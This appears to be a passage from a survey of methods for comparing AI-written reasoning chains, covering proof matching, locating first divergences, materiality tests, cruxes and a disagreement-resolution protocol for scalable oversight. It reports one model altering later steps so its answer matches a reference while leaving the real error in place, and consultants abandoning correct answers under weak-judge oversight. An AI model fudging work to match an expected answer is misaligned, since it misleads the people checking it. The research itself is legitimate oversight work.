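| Theorem | The two proofs | Candidates | Kept at 0.75 | What the kept candidates match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The primes are infinite | Claude's proof, and Gemini's version written from its outline | 4 | 4 | Everything except a definition of "prime" |
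| Cauchy–Schwarz inequality | One uses a quadratic's discriminant, the other unit vectors | 6 | 2 | The shared definition and the theorem |
| The real numbers are uncountable | One uses a diagonal argument, the other measure theory | 6 | 2 | The shared definition and the conclusion |
| Mean value theorem | Claude's detailed proof, and a shorter version by GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 4 | Both theorems, one proof, and six nodes with a single node |

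Twelve of the 21 candidates passed the filter. The output fits what the proofs were meant to show, since rewritten proofs match almost throughout and proofs by different methods match only in their definitions and conclusions. But this is a demonstration on examples the researchers constructed themselves. They also judged all 21 candidates without independent evaluation and describe the confidence scores as uncalibrated.

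The scores split cleanly at 0.75 partly because the model's instructions require a score below 0.75 for proofs with materially different central methods. The fixed rules are cruder. One gave a confidence of 0.60 to two unrelated lemmas in the Cauchy–Schwarz proofs only because each proof contained exactly one lemma.

ProofDiff could pair steps for a disagreement detector, but it does not check whether paired steps contradict each other. A comparator or a mathematician would still have to judge each pair. An unpaired step isn't evidence of a conflict. The system marks it "unresolved" until a reviewer decides that it is unique to one proof.

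A simpler method gives only a score for how much two solutions differ. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, have a language model summarise each solution as a short list of steps. If the shorter list has m steps a and the longer list has steps b, the distance is

D = (1/m) Σ min (1 − cos(a, b)),

where the minimum is over the steps b and the sum is over the steps a. If one solution is only a more detailed version of the other, every step in the shorter list has a close match and D stays low.

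Ju and colleagues used the score to pick the two most different solutions to each of 100 maths problems. A model judge classified the two solutions as using different strategies for 53% of the problems, compared with 40% when the program embedded the whole solutions and 27% for random pairs. An earlier check with a model judge had found that all the solutions followed a single strategy in 58% of the problems from which these 100 came. If so, no method should have succeeded on much more than 42%. The two checks evidently used different standards of what counts as a different strategy, so the 53% is only a rough guide.

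### Agreement for different reasons

In ordinary reasoning, as the first section noted, two answers can agree for conflicting reasons. For example, both bridge reports could recommend closing the bridge to lorries, one because the girders are weak and the other because the girders are sound but the piers are sinking.

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three AI agents that correctly choose atropine as the first treatment for a dangerously slow heartbeat. Each agent explains the drug's effect through a different biological target, though, and at most one of the explanations can be right.

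Wang and Yang compared the reasoning of agents that had chosen the same answer. Their program splits each explanation into steps and matches each step with the most similar one in the other explanation. A natural language inference (NLI) model flags contradictions, which receive the lowest possible score. Three agents based on Qwen 2.5 72B answered 499 questions from MedThink-Bench, then debated for one round. Among agents that agreed, the contradiction rate fell from 0.144 before the debate to 0.054 after it, but the average similarity of their reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion, because the agents seem to agree more while their reasoning becomes less similar.

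The fall in contradictions is less reliable than the drop in alignment, a score that combines similarity and contradictions. The comparison excludes the 14% of questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate. Counting all of these as full contradictions would put the contradiction rate above that of agents that never debated, but alignment would still be lower. On a second set, the multiple-choice questions of MedQA, debate had almost no effect on alignment.

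The contradiction rate also misses conflicts, because the paper's formula counts a step as contradicted only if it contradicts every step in the other explanation. Non-contradiction works poorly for finding a claim's best match for the same reason.

Wang and Yang then took the 50 correct answers with the least aligned reasoning from each set of questions and sorted them by fixed rules. The counts for ordinary debate are:

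| Why the reasoning did not align | MedQA | MedThink-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Different reasoning without contradictions | 23 | 18 |
| An agent adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning | 11 | 15 |
| One explanation had more than twice as many steps | 12 | 15 |
| Contradictory premises | 2 | 1 |
| Different terms for the same concept | 2 | 1 |

Only three of these 100 cases are meaningful disagreements. Wang and Yang class different reasoning without contradictions as severe, but it is the informal equivalent of two valid proofs of the same theorem. If one doctor recommends a drug because of a blood test and another because of a scan, their agreement may be more convincing than if both had relied on the test. An answer adopted without reasoning is a different problem, because it adds a vote without adding evidence.

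The low number of contradictions may partly reflect vague writing. In another version of the debate, each agent had to support every claim with a named medical fact and state whether it agreed with a specific claim by another agent. Contradictory premises then accounted for 27 of the 100 least aligned cases. Some increase was likely anyway, because the first two categories in the table disappeared and other cases took their place. But this format also had a higher contradiction rate after debate (0.127 compared with 0.054 on MedThink-Bench). This supports Wang and Yang's view that explicit claims expose conflicts that looser text hides.

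Two explanations can have little overlap without conflicting. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions. On average, two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but only 8.8% of the medical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. Omissions alone could produce a figure that low. If each model cites ten relevant concepts and two of these are the same, the overlap is 2 out of 18, or 11%, even if every concept supports the answer.

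Agreement between models can be safer to trust when their reasons differ. In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five agents decide whether to keep or remove each of 600 social media posts. The agents reached the same decision on 142 posts, and on 118 of these their reasoning was dissimilar. Human annotators disagreed less about those 118 posts (0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1) than about the 24 on which the agents' reasoning was similar (0.64). "Dissimilar" is a loose label, though. *When AI Agents Disagree Like Humans*, an earlier study with the same set-up, set the threshold for similar reasoning well above the average, so most posts fell below it. All five agents were also the same model with different instructions, so they could all make the same mistakes.

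## Locating the first step where two chains of reasoning part

The cost estimates in the bridge reports, $6.2 million and $9.4 million, are the results of two calculations. A distance between whole proofs, like those in the previous section, would show how much the calculations differ but not where. An engineer could check both from beginning to end, but it would be quicker to go straight to the divergent step, the first step at which two chains of reasoning assert or do incompatible things. Computer scientists have solved the problem of finding this step for programs, and the methods for prose imitate their solution but are much less reliable.

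### Searching by halves

*Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes how someone with a weak computer can hand a long computation to several powerful servers and be guaranteed the right result as long as at least one server is honest. The approach takes its name from the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation*.

*Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (Nehab and Teixeira, 2022) describes the case of two servers. Both start from the same state (the full contents of the machine's memory), and each step determines the next state. Each server reports a hash of its final state, a short fingerprint that two different states will practically never share. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for the cause.

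Suppose the computation has 1,024 steps. The servers agree on the state at the start and disagree at the end, so the referee asks both for the hash after step 512. If the answers match, the referee searches the second half; otherwise, it searches the first. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so after ten questions one step remains, and the servers agree on the state before it but not after it. The referee carries out that step and rejects any server whose result is different. A computation of a billion steps would take 30 questions.

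The referee can miss the first step on which the servers differ. Suppose that, in an eight-step computation, their states match after step 1, differ after steps 2 and 3, match again after steps 4 and 5, and differ from step 6 onwards. The referee asks about step 4 first, sees a match and searches only the second half, so it finds step 6 and misses the difference at step 2. Step 6 is still enough to catch a false result, because at least one server must have got it wrong.

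Nehab and Teixeira's own method finds the first difference by making each server commit to its whole history in advance. The server hashes every state, then hashes the results in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until a single hash remains. Each combined hash covers a stretch of the history. In the eight-step example, the hashes for steps 1 to 4 differ even though the states match again after step 4, so the search goes into the first half and ends at step 2. A hash of everything up to a given step would work in the same way. Once two histories differ, later steps cannot make them match again, so there is only one point where agreement changes to disagreement.

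The commitment also stops a server from changing what it has reported. Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira (2024) explain in *Dave* that, without the commitment, a dishonest participant could report the right final state and then lose the dispute on purpose by giving false intermediate states. In one of Nehab and Teixeira's experiments, an honest participant took 128 minutes to defeat 300 dishonest ones in a dispute over about ten billion instructions.

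### Allowing for rounding

Exact comparison is too strict for some computations. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so two correct runs of the same neural network can differ slightly almost from the start.

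In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) set a tolerance for each operation in a network. They ran each network on the same 50 inputs on several kinds of chip and recorded how far the results of each operation differed. The tolerance is three times the largest difference at each point of the distribution. In a dispute, one party divides the network into parts and the other picks the first part whose output falls outside its tolerance. The two parties repeat this within the chosen part until a single operation remains, which a referee can check.

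In tests on 1,000 inputs, honest runs never triggered a dispute. Yao and colleagues also tried to change a network's answer through alterations small enough to stay within the tolerances, but never succeeded. When they replaced these tolerances with much looser theoretical limits on rounding error, up to 2.4% of attacks on one language model worked.

A similarity threshold for comparing steps in prose is also a tolerance. Programs often apply one threshold to every step, whereas Yao and colleagues measured the harmless variation separately for each operation. A step that gives a price needs a much tighter tolerance than one that describes the site.

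### Two calculations in prose

Suppose the bridge reports arrive at their cost estimates like this:

| Step | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new bridge will be 50 metres long and 10 metres wide. | The new bridge will be 10 metres wide and 50 metres long. |
| 2 | Demolishing the old bridge will cost $0.7 million. | Rebuilding the approach roads will cost $0.5 million. |
| 3 | Rebuilding the approach roads will cost $0.5 million. | Demolishing the old bridge will cost $0.7 million. |
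| 4 | The deck will have an area of 500 square metres. | The area of the deck will be 500 square metres. |
| 5 | Construction costs $10,000 per square metre of deck. | Construction costs $16,400 per square metre of deck. |
| 6 | Construction will cost $5.0 million. | Construction will cost $8.2 million. |
| 7 | Demolition and the approach roads add $1.2 million. | The approach roads and demolition add $1.2 million. |
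| 8 | The total is $6.2 million. | The total is $9.4 million. |

A comparison of exact wording puts the first difference at step 1. A program that ignores wording and compares steps with the same number finds the first difference at step 2, where the reports only list two costs in a different order. The first conflict is at step 5. A binary search would check steps 4, 6 and 5 and end there, but only because it would never check step 2.

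Real reports are also less tidy than the table. Prose has no fixed steps, so one writer may cover in a sentence what another spreads over a page. Two correct arguments can present the same facts in different orders, as long as each fact comes after those it depends on. Reports also have no equivalent of the machine's memory to compare, since the state after step 4 would be everything the report has established so far, including assumptions it never mentions. A referee cannot just carry out step 5 either, because nothing in the first four steps determines the price of construction.

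### Cutting and matching steps

A program first has to divide each chain into steps. It can split the finished text, as the tree method described below does. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) instead have the model mark the end of each thought as it writes. They argue that splitting the text afterwards can leave incomplete pieces.

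Good step boundaries do not guarantee that the steps of two solutions correspond. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) gives the example of a problem about how many kitchens there are in a space station with three identical sections and 72 rooms. The three-step reference solution divides 72 by three to get 24 rooms per section, subtracts the bedrooms and bathrooms to get five kitchens, and multiplies by three to get 15. A student instead sets up an equation for x, the number of kitchens per section, and correctly reaches x = 5 at the fifth step. At the sixth and last step, the student forgets to multiply by three and gives five as the total for the station. Matching the steps by number would put the first difference at step 1, although the student's reasoning is sound until step 6.

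Matching steps by meaning avoids that mistake, but it has the comparator's weaknesses. The two versions of step 5 are identical except for the price, so a program that treats a close match as agreement would miss the conflict. It is safer to use similarity only to pair the steps, and then have an NLI model or a model judge check each pair for a contradiction.

### Merging chains into a tree

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, combine several chains into one tree. Their system, AgentAuditor, is meant for groups of models that usually settle on an answer by majority vote. It works as follows:

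1. Split each chain into steps and compute an embedding of each step.
2. Add the chains to the tree one at a time. If a step is similar enough to a step that already follows the current point, merge the two. Otherwise, start a new branch.
3. Wherever the tree branches, give a model judge the steps before the split and the next few steps on each branch. The judge picks the branch with the better reasoning.
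4. Follow the chosen branch to the next split and repeat until an answer remains.

The judge also sees how many chains support each branch. Models tend to side with the majority even when its reasoning is weaker, so Yang and colleagues trained the judge on examples where the number of supporters was a poor guide to the right branch. In one case, the judge rejected a branch that mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes and another that added a person the question never mentioned.

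With four ways of organising the group and four sets of questions, AgentAuditor was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The table compares it with other ways of choosing an answer. The accuracy figures are for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the costs are averages across tasks:

| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right | Tokens per question |
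|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | None |
| Judge that reads every chain in full | 90% | 7% | 1,762 |
| Model that solves the problem again | 77% | 35% | 2,046 |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% | 973 |

On problems from the AMC, a maths competition, AgentAuditor had a smaller advantage over a judge that reads whole chains. It recovered 82% of the right minority answers, compared with 73% for the other judge. Some of the gain may come from training AgentAuditor's judge on the training portions of the same question sets, rather than from looking only at the points where the chains split.

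All the models had three to eight billion parameters. On GSM8K, the gain over majority voting was 3.3 to 4.1 points for the weakest model but only 0.4 to 0.7 for the strongest, which already got over 92% of the problems right. These tests measure final answers, so they don't show how often a split in the tree marks a real disagreement.

The bridge calculations show how a split can mislead. The two versions of step 1 would merge. At step 2, the program would compare the cost of demolition with the cost of the approach roads, probably find them too different, and start a new branch. It would never compare the later steps of Report B with those of Report A, because it compares each step only with those that follow the same point in the tree. A lower threshold would not help, because one low enough to merge the two versions of step 2 would almost certainly also merge the two versions of step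 5, which share nearly all their words. The program would then treat the conflicting prices as agreement.

The judge might still find the conflict if it received at least four steps from each branch, because those steps would include both prices. With fewer, it would have to choose between two harmless orderings. Yang and colleagues included an option to keep several branches open, because one bad early choice can permanently discard the right answer. Accuracy fell when they removed this option.

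### Using dependencies instead of order

A graph can show which steps rely on which others, regardless of the order in which they are presented. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds such a graph from five chains written by one model. A language model turns each chain into a graph of steps and logical links, and a program merges the graphs. The program gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 in each chain, averages the weights over the five chains, and deletes links that average below 0.3. A new chain then follows the remaining links.

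This method is designed to produce a better solution, so it removes the disagreements a detector is meant to find. A link that appears in only one chain can average at most 1/5, so the method always deletes it, even if that chain is the only correct one. A detector could use the same graph but report the deleted links.

Once we know which steps depend on which, we can better define where two calculations part. A divergent step is a pair of matched steps that conflict even though everything they rely on agrees. In the bridge calculations, steps 5, 6 and 8 conflict. Step 6 relies on the price in step 5, and step 8 relies on step 6, so both of their conflicts come from the conflict in step 5. Step 5 relies on no earlier step, so it is the only divergent step. The change of order at steps 2 and 3 has no effect because neither relies on the other.

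ProofDiff, described in the previous section, reconstructs dependencies of this kind for informal proofs. But a missing dependency can cause errors. If the program failed to record that step 6 relies on step 5, it would report two divergent steps, and the engineer would check the construction cost separately from the price that determines it.

### Signals inside the model

In *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) look for divergence in a model's hidden states at each token, without dividing the text into meaningful steps. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 maths problems and kept the 84% of problems that had both right and wrong solutions. They moved a 100-token window through each solution, 25 tokens at a time.

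The hidden states in a window form a cloud of 100 points. Chen and colleagues compared clouds by their Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one cloud must move to match the other. For each window in a wrong solution, they recorded the distance to the most similar window in any right solution, and vice versa. Using the most similar window avoids penalising a solution only for taking a different valid route. To check whether the reasoning was still on track, they had the model finish the solution 16 times from the end of each window and counted the correct answers.

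As the solutions went on, the average distance rose and the average success rate fell, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between the two averages. This figure exaggerates how well the distance locates mistakes, because both quantities change with position in the text. Among windows at similar positions, the correlation was only −0.055 early in the solutions and −0.225 late in them.

A better test is whether the two quantities change together within a single solution. At points where the success rate changed by at least one answer in 16, the correlation between changes in the two quantities was −0.42. Many of those changes in success rate must have been due to chance. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 16 attempts has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, twice the minimum change that Chen and colleagues counted. Such noise tends to weaken a correlation, so the true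 relationship could be stronger.

The paper also proves that distances should rise after two solutions part. Suppose the hidden states of a right and a wrong solution follow the same distribution up to some point and different ones afterwards. Let D be the true distance between the later distributions, and let η be an upper limit on the error from using a finite number of tokens. The expected distance is then at most η before the point and at least D − η after it, so it must rise if D is greater than 2η.

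However, η is proportional to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of tokens in a window and d is the number of values in a hidden state. With 100 tokens and 3,000 values, this factor is 0.998, so using a whole window instead of one token hardly reduces the limit. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for real models, and the case for the method depends on the measurements. The proof also assumes that the solutions never rejoin, although the paper discusses an extension to several points of divergence.

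Chen and colleagues designed the method for training, and it gives more weight to the parts of a solution where right and wrong attempts differ most. For one model, this raised the average score on five sets of maths problems from 49.6 to 51.2. When they replaced the Wasserstein distance with the cosine between the average hidden states of two windows, training went slightly worse than with no weighting, so averaging evidently loses much of the useful information.

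The method cannot compare two bridge reports without an answer key showing which final answers are right. It also needs access to the model's internals. Different models represent text differently, so their hidden states are not directly comparable. A third model could process both reports, but nobody has shown that distances between its hidden states would indicate where the reports disagree.

### First divergence and first error

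In a refereed computation, each step has only one correct result, so at least one server is wrong at the step where they part. Prose gives no such guarantee. The first divergence between two chains can come before the first error, after it or without any error at all. The steps in this table refer to variations on the bridge calculations:

| Case | Example | First divergence | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
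| One wrong price | Construction really costs $10,000 per square metre. | Step 5 | Step 5 |
| Harmless difference | One report gives the area in square feet and the other in square metres, and the totals match. | None in substance | None |
| Chains that rejoin | One report gives the wrong area but uses the right one to work out the cost. | Step 4 | Step 4 |
| Shared earlier error | The new bridge has to be 12 metres wide, not 10. | Step 5 | Step 1 |
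| Several divergences | The prices differ, and one report also adds $1 million for traffic control at step 7. | Step 5, then step 7 | Depends on who is right |
| Later error | The reports use different but equally sound methods, and one contains a mistake in multiplication at step 6. | The choice of method | Step 6 |

An error that both reports share is the most dangerous kind because comparing them doesn't reveal it. Suppose an engineer confirms the price of $10,000 at step 5. Report A then seems to be right, and its estimate of $6.2 million is within the council's budget of $7 million. But if both reports have the width wrong and the bridge has to be 12 metres wide, the deck covers 600 square metres and the total is $7.2 million. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentAuditor cannot recover the right answer when every chain contains the same mistake.

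When two chains diverge at several steps, resolving the first divergence does not reconcile their totals, so a detector should continue past it. It can replace the disputed figure in one chain with the figure from the other, recalculate everything that depends on it, and compare the chains again. If both reports used the same price, the only remaining difference would be the $1 million for traffic control. The next section discusses how much each difference matters to the council's decision.

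### Finding an error with a second solution

A second solution can help a model find the first error in a chain of reasoning, but mainly when the steps of the two match up. Srivatsa and colleagues gave six models wrong solutions to maths problems and asked for the first wrong step. In one version, the models saw only the problem and the wrong solution. In another, they also saw a correct reference solution. In a third, they first used the reference to write a corrected copy of the wrong solution, changing as little as possible, and then compared the copy with the wrong solution.

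The table shows how often some of the models found the exact step on a set of harder problems whose solutions averaged about 13 steps. Random guessing was right 10% of the time.

| Model | Wrong solution alone | With a reference solution | With a corrected copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% | 44% | 49% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 43% | 50% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 20% | 24% | 33% |
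| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 22% | 29% | 21% |

On easier school problems, GPT-4o improved from 54% to 64% with a reference solution and 65% with a corrected copy. The models date from 2024, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to current ones, but the pattern is still informative. Among the features that Srivatsa and colleagues examined, the best predictor of success was how well the second solution matched the student's steps up to the error. The least important was whether the model could solve the problem itself.

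Some errors were also harder to locate than others. When a student had misunderstood the question, the models tended to point to a step well after the real mistake. Similarly, if one report covered a bridge for cars only and another covered a bridge that also carried lorries, the difference might first become visible in the price per square metre.

To apply the idea of a corrected copy, a detector could have a model rewrite Report A's calculation to reflect Report B's claims, changing as little as possible. The two versions would then be easy to compare line by line. But the model might change the wrong step. Qwen2.5-72B-Math often left the original error in place and introduced new errors later so that the final answer matched the reference. In the bridge example, a model could keep the price of $10,000 and raise the other costs at step 7 from $1.2 million to $4.4 million. The total would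 be $9.4 million, as in Report B, but the engineer would investigate step 7 instead of the price.

These tests always used a correct reference. When two reports disagree, nobody knows which one to use as the reference, so a council should expect worse results.

Ling and colleagues found that knowing only the correct final answer did not help newer models find the first error in a solution. Across 600 solutions, the four models tested, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the first error in 58% to 66% of cases without the answer and 59% to 67% with it. A final answer can show that a solution is wrong, but it contains no steps to compare with those in the solution.

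The models found 71% to 77% of first errors when the fault was an invalid step, but only 47% to 61% in a category that included missing conditions. Missing conditions are common in reports, and the safety claims without their headings are one example. All four models are small or inexpensive, so the strongest current models may do better.

### Restarting from the disputed step

Another way to test a suspected step is to have the model continue again from just before it. Samanta and colleagues did this with a seven-billion-parameter model's incorrect solutions to programming problems, which averaged about 17 steps. The model marked its own suspected first error, then made four new attempts from the preceding step. Claude Opus 4.5 separately marked the first error in each solution.

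About half the time, the small model chose the step Claude had marked or an earlier one, so the new attempts started from sound reasoning. In 28.7% of these cases, at least one of the four attempts succeeded. When the small model chose a later step, the attempts started from reasoning that already contained the error, and the rate was only 16.3%. Because the first group includes choices that were too early, the small model identified the exact step less than half the time.

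These success rates depend on automatic tests of the finished programs, and a bridge report has no such tests. The council could still use restarts to learn how stable the disagreement is. Each model would receive the first four steps, which the two reports share apart from their order, and be asked several times to continue. If the model behind Report A sometimes wrote $10,000 and sometimes $16,400, the conflict at step 5 would partly reflect chance. If each model gave its original price every time, the engineer would have one specific figure to look up.

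## Which disagreements change the conclusion

A disagreement is material if settling it would change the conclusion or the recommended action. For example, one report might put the cost of a new bridge at $6.2 million and another at $6.6 million. An engineer might trace the gap to a single price, but if the town could afford either figure, the difference wouldn't matter to the council.

### The substitution test

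A simple test for materiality has three steps:

1. Take the disputed claim out of Report A and put Report B's claim in its place.
2. Keep the rest of Report A's argument, but recalculate anything that depends on the new claim.
3. Check whether Report A's conclusion still follows.

Suppose Report A argues for replacing a bridge in 2027 because an 18-tonne fire engine has to be able to cross the river, and the present bridge could carry only 12 tonnes even after repairs. According to the report, a new bridge could carry the fire engine and would cost $6.2 million, which fits the $7 million budget. Suppose also that Report B gives a different opening year and load limit.

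| Disputed claim | Report A | Report B | Report A's argument with Report B's claim | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 1930s | 1951 | The town still needs a stronger bridge and can afford one. | No |
| Load limit after repairs | 12 tonnes | 26 tonnes | Repairs would be enough for the fire engine, so the case for replacement fails. | Yes |
| Cost of a new bridge | $6.2 million | $9.4 million | The town cannot afford a new bridge in 2027. | Yes |

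The size of a difference is a poor guide to whether it matters. With this budget, a gap between $6.9 million and $7.1 million matters, even though the much larger gap between $3.2 million and $6.2 million does not.

The result can also depend on which report receives the substitute, so a detector should run the test in both directions. The lower estimate undermines Report B's argument if the report recommends repair only because a new bridge costs too much, but not if it recommends repair because repaired girders would last ten years at a fraction of the price. When a report omits a claim, the detector can add it. If the bat licence took two years to obtain, adding A5 to Report B would rule out repairs in 2027.

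A negative result shows only that the choice between the two claims doesn't matter. If both are wrong, the true figure could still change the decision.

### Where the test fails

Sometimes two disagreements change the conclusion only when combined. Suppose Report A's total includes $0.7 million for demolition and $0.5 million for the approach roads, while Report B's figures are $1.2 million and $1.0 million. Using either of Report B's figures raises Report A's total to $6.7 million, which the town can afford, but using both raises it to $7.2 million, which the town can't afford.

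Independent supports for a conclusion cause the same trouble. Report A might recommend closing the bridge to lorries because the girders are weak and because the piers are sinking. Either reason would be enough, so under the test, a dispute over each one counts as immaterial, even if Report A is wrong about both. Sabien (2017), in *Double Crux*, mentions people who have eight reasons for a view, any five of which would be sufficient. Their conclusion would survive the loss of any three reasons but not a fourth.

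Testing every combination of 20 disputed claims would take over a million trials. A faster method starts by replacing all of Report A's disputed claims with Report B's. If Report A's conclusion no longer holds, the method restores A's claims one at a time, switching back to B's claim whenever the restoration makes the conclusion hold again. After 21 trials, this leaves a smaller set of B's claims that still overturns the conclusion. The method can miss other such sets, and claims with opposite effects, such as a higher price and a narrower bridge, can cancel out. If the conclusion still holds with all of B's claims but the reports make different recommendations, they probably differ in their aims or in how they reason from the facts.

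### Cruxes

A crux is a disputed premise, inference or subquestion on which the parties' answers depend. Sabien describes a technique from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Two people who disagree about one statement look for a second disputed statement, chosen so that either person would change their mind about the first if they changed their mind about the second. This amounts to a substitution test that succeeds in both directions. For example, if they disagree about school uniforms, the crux might be whether uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another. Sabien counts finding a crux as progress even before anyone settles it, because both people now agree on what evidence would resolve their disagreement.

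Some disagreements have no single crux of this kind. In 2023, 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The two groups also tended to have different cruxes, so an answer would often move only one of them. The researchers did not know how the answers to different questions were correlated, so the combined effect of several cruxes was uncertain.

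If a model could predict what its recommendation would depend on, that would save work. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this on forecasts in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* For each of 59 basketball games, a model listed the likely cruxes and then forecast the winner nine times. It then compared every pair of forecasts and listed the factual questions on which they disagreed. A program grouped equivalent questions from the two lists. Only 13.4% of the groups contained questions from both lists, compared with 39.2% expected if the questions had been shuffled between the lists at random. For one game, the model listed free throws as a possible crux, but its forecasts disagreed on questions such as how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball in an earlier game.

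Cruxes taken from a single forecast came closer, with an overlap of 18.8% against 25.1% for shuffling, but missed many of the cruxes that the full comparison found. This favours comparing finished reports over asking a model what its report will depend on. However, Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally and did not measure how far settling each one would have moved the forecast. They also leave open how to extract cruxes from reports and plans, which do not end in a probability.

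### Having the models resolve the disagreement

Two models can also look for the crux together. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol in which two strong models, called consultants, discuss a question before a weaker model judges the result:

1. Each consultant answers a multiple-choice question alone and explains its reasoning in four or five steps. The discussion goes ahead only if the answers differ.
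2. Each reads the other's answer and reasoning, lists every conflict, and decides which side has the stronger argument on each.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, restates its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
4. The consultants repeat the second and third steps until they agree or have had five turns.
5. The judge reads the final answers and reasoning and chooses an answer. It can overrule an agreement.

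In the debates that served as a comparison, each consultant had to defend its first answer for five rounds.

One question asks for an intermediate result on the way to making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly chose 3/7, since (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24, and GPT-4o chose 6. On the first turn, they persuaded each other and swapped answers, and on the second they swapped back. On the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7, while Claude kept 3/7 and noted that the rival calculation, 3 × 7 + 3, left out a 7. The crux was whether a solution had to use all four numbers.

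The full test had 620 difficult questions on which exactly one consultant was initially right, so picking a consultant at random would score 50%. The table shows the average accuracy for two small judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Consultants argue separately | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
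| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always follow the stronger consultant | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution clearly beat debate, which did no better than picking a consultant at random. Always following the stronger consultant would have worked slightly better than disagreement resolution, but that requires knowing which consultant is stronger. Jiang and colleagues also ran a version in which each consultant was right about half the time. Across its 12 combinations of consultants, judges and question sets, accuracy averaged about 59% with disagreement resolution and about 42% with debate. Disagreement resolution therefore does more than defer to the better model, though its gain over picking at random is modest.

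The judge contributed little. Its accuracy is approximately

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + q × P(consultants still disagree),

where q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. In a debate the consultants always still disagree, so everything depends on q, which is close to one half for a weak judge. In disagreement resolution, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the consultants ended in agreement in 607 of 619 cases and the judge accepted their answer in 605. Nearly all the errors were therefore what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which the consultant with the right answer gives it up. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the protocol beat debate only for the weakest judges. For stronger ones, debate was about three percentage points better.

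Agreement traps are a serious problem for a council because they remove the disagreement that would have prompted someone to call an engineer. Both bridge reports could also be wrong, a case the test excluded. The instructions require listing every conflict, but not checking which ones would change the answer. If the council used this protocol, it should keep the original reports and the first-turn conflicts, and run the substitution test on those conflicts.

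### Grading disagreements by significance

A model judge can also grade the importance of each disagreement directly. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, did this in an audit of 102 handbooks for transplant patients from 23 US centres. A model answered 1,115 patients' questions using one handbook at a time, and a judge compared the answers in pairs. The judge gave each pair one of five labels:

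| Label | Relation between the answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At least one handbook doesn't cover the topic. | Only one handbook gives dietary advice. | 78.9% of all pairs |
| Consistent | They make the same recommendation. | Both advise against grapefruit. | 7.1% of the rest |
| Complementary | They are compatible but differ in detail or scope. | Both list side effects, and one also explains how to manage them. | 75.4% of the rest |
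| Divergent | They differ in a way that would change what patients do. | One recommends exercise after six weeks, the other after eight to twelve. | 12.9% of the rest |
| Contradictory | They give directly opposed guidance. | One allows living donors with an incompatible blood group, and the other rules them out. | Under 0.1% of the rest |

A first pass removed the 78.9% of pairs with an absent answer. The judge could still label the remaining pairs as absent, which probably accounts for the missing 4.5% of them. For divergent and contradictory pairs, the judge also named the point of disagreement in a short phrase, such as the timing of pregnancy after a transplant, and rated its clinical significance as low, medium or high.

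"Divergent" is close in meaning to "material" because it depends on what a reader would do. The audit found roughly 156,000 divergent pairs but only about 90 contradictory ones, so a detector limited to directly opposed advice would have missed almost every disagreement that could affect a patient.

The judge was much better at labelling relations than at grading importance. Two people labelled 200 pairs and agreed on 146. On those 146, the judge's agreement with them was 0.842, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure overstates the judge's performance because it excludes the 54 pairs on which the two people disagreed. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) gives a related warning that when people disagree, pooling their labels often makes model judges seem to match or surpass them. Even on the pairs where the two people agreed, the judge's F1 score was 0.99 for contradictory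 pairs but only 0.69 for divergent ones.

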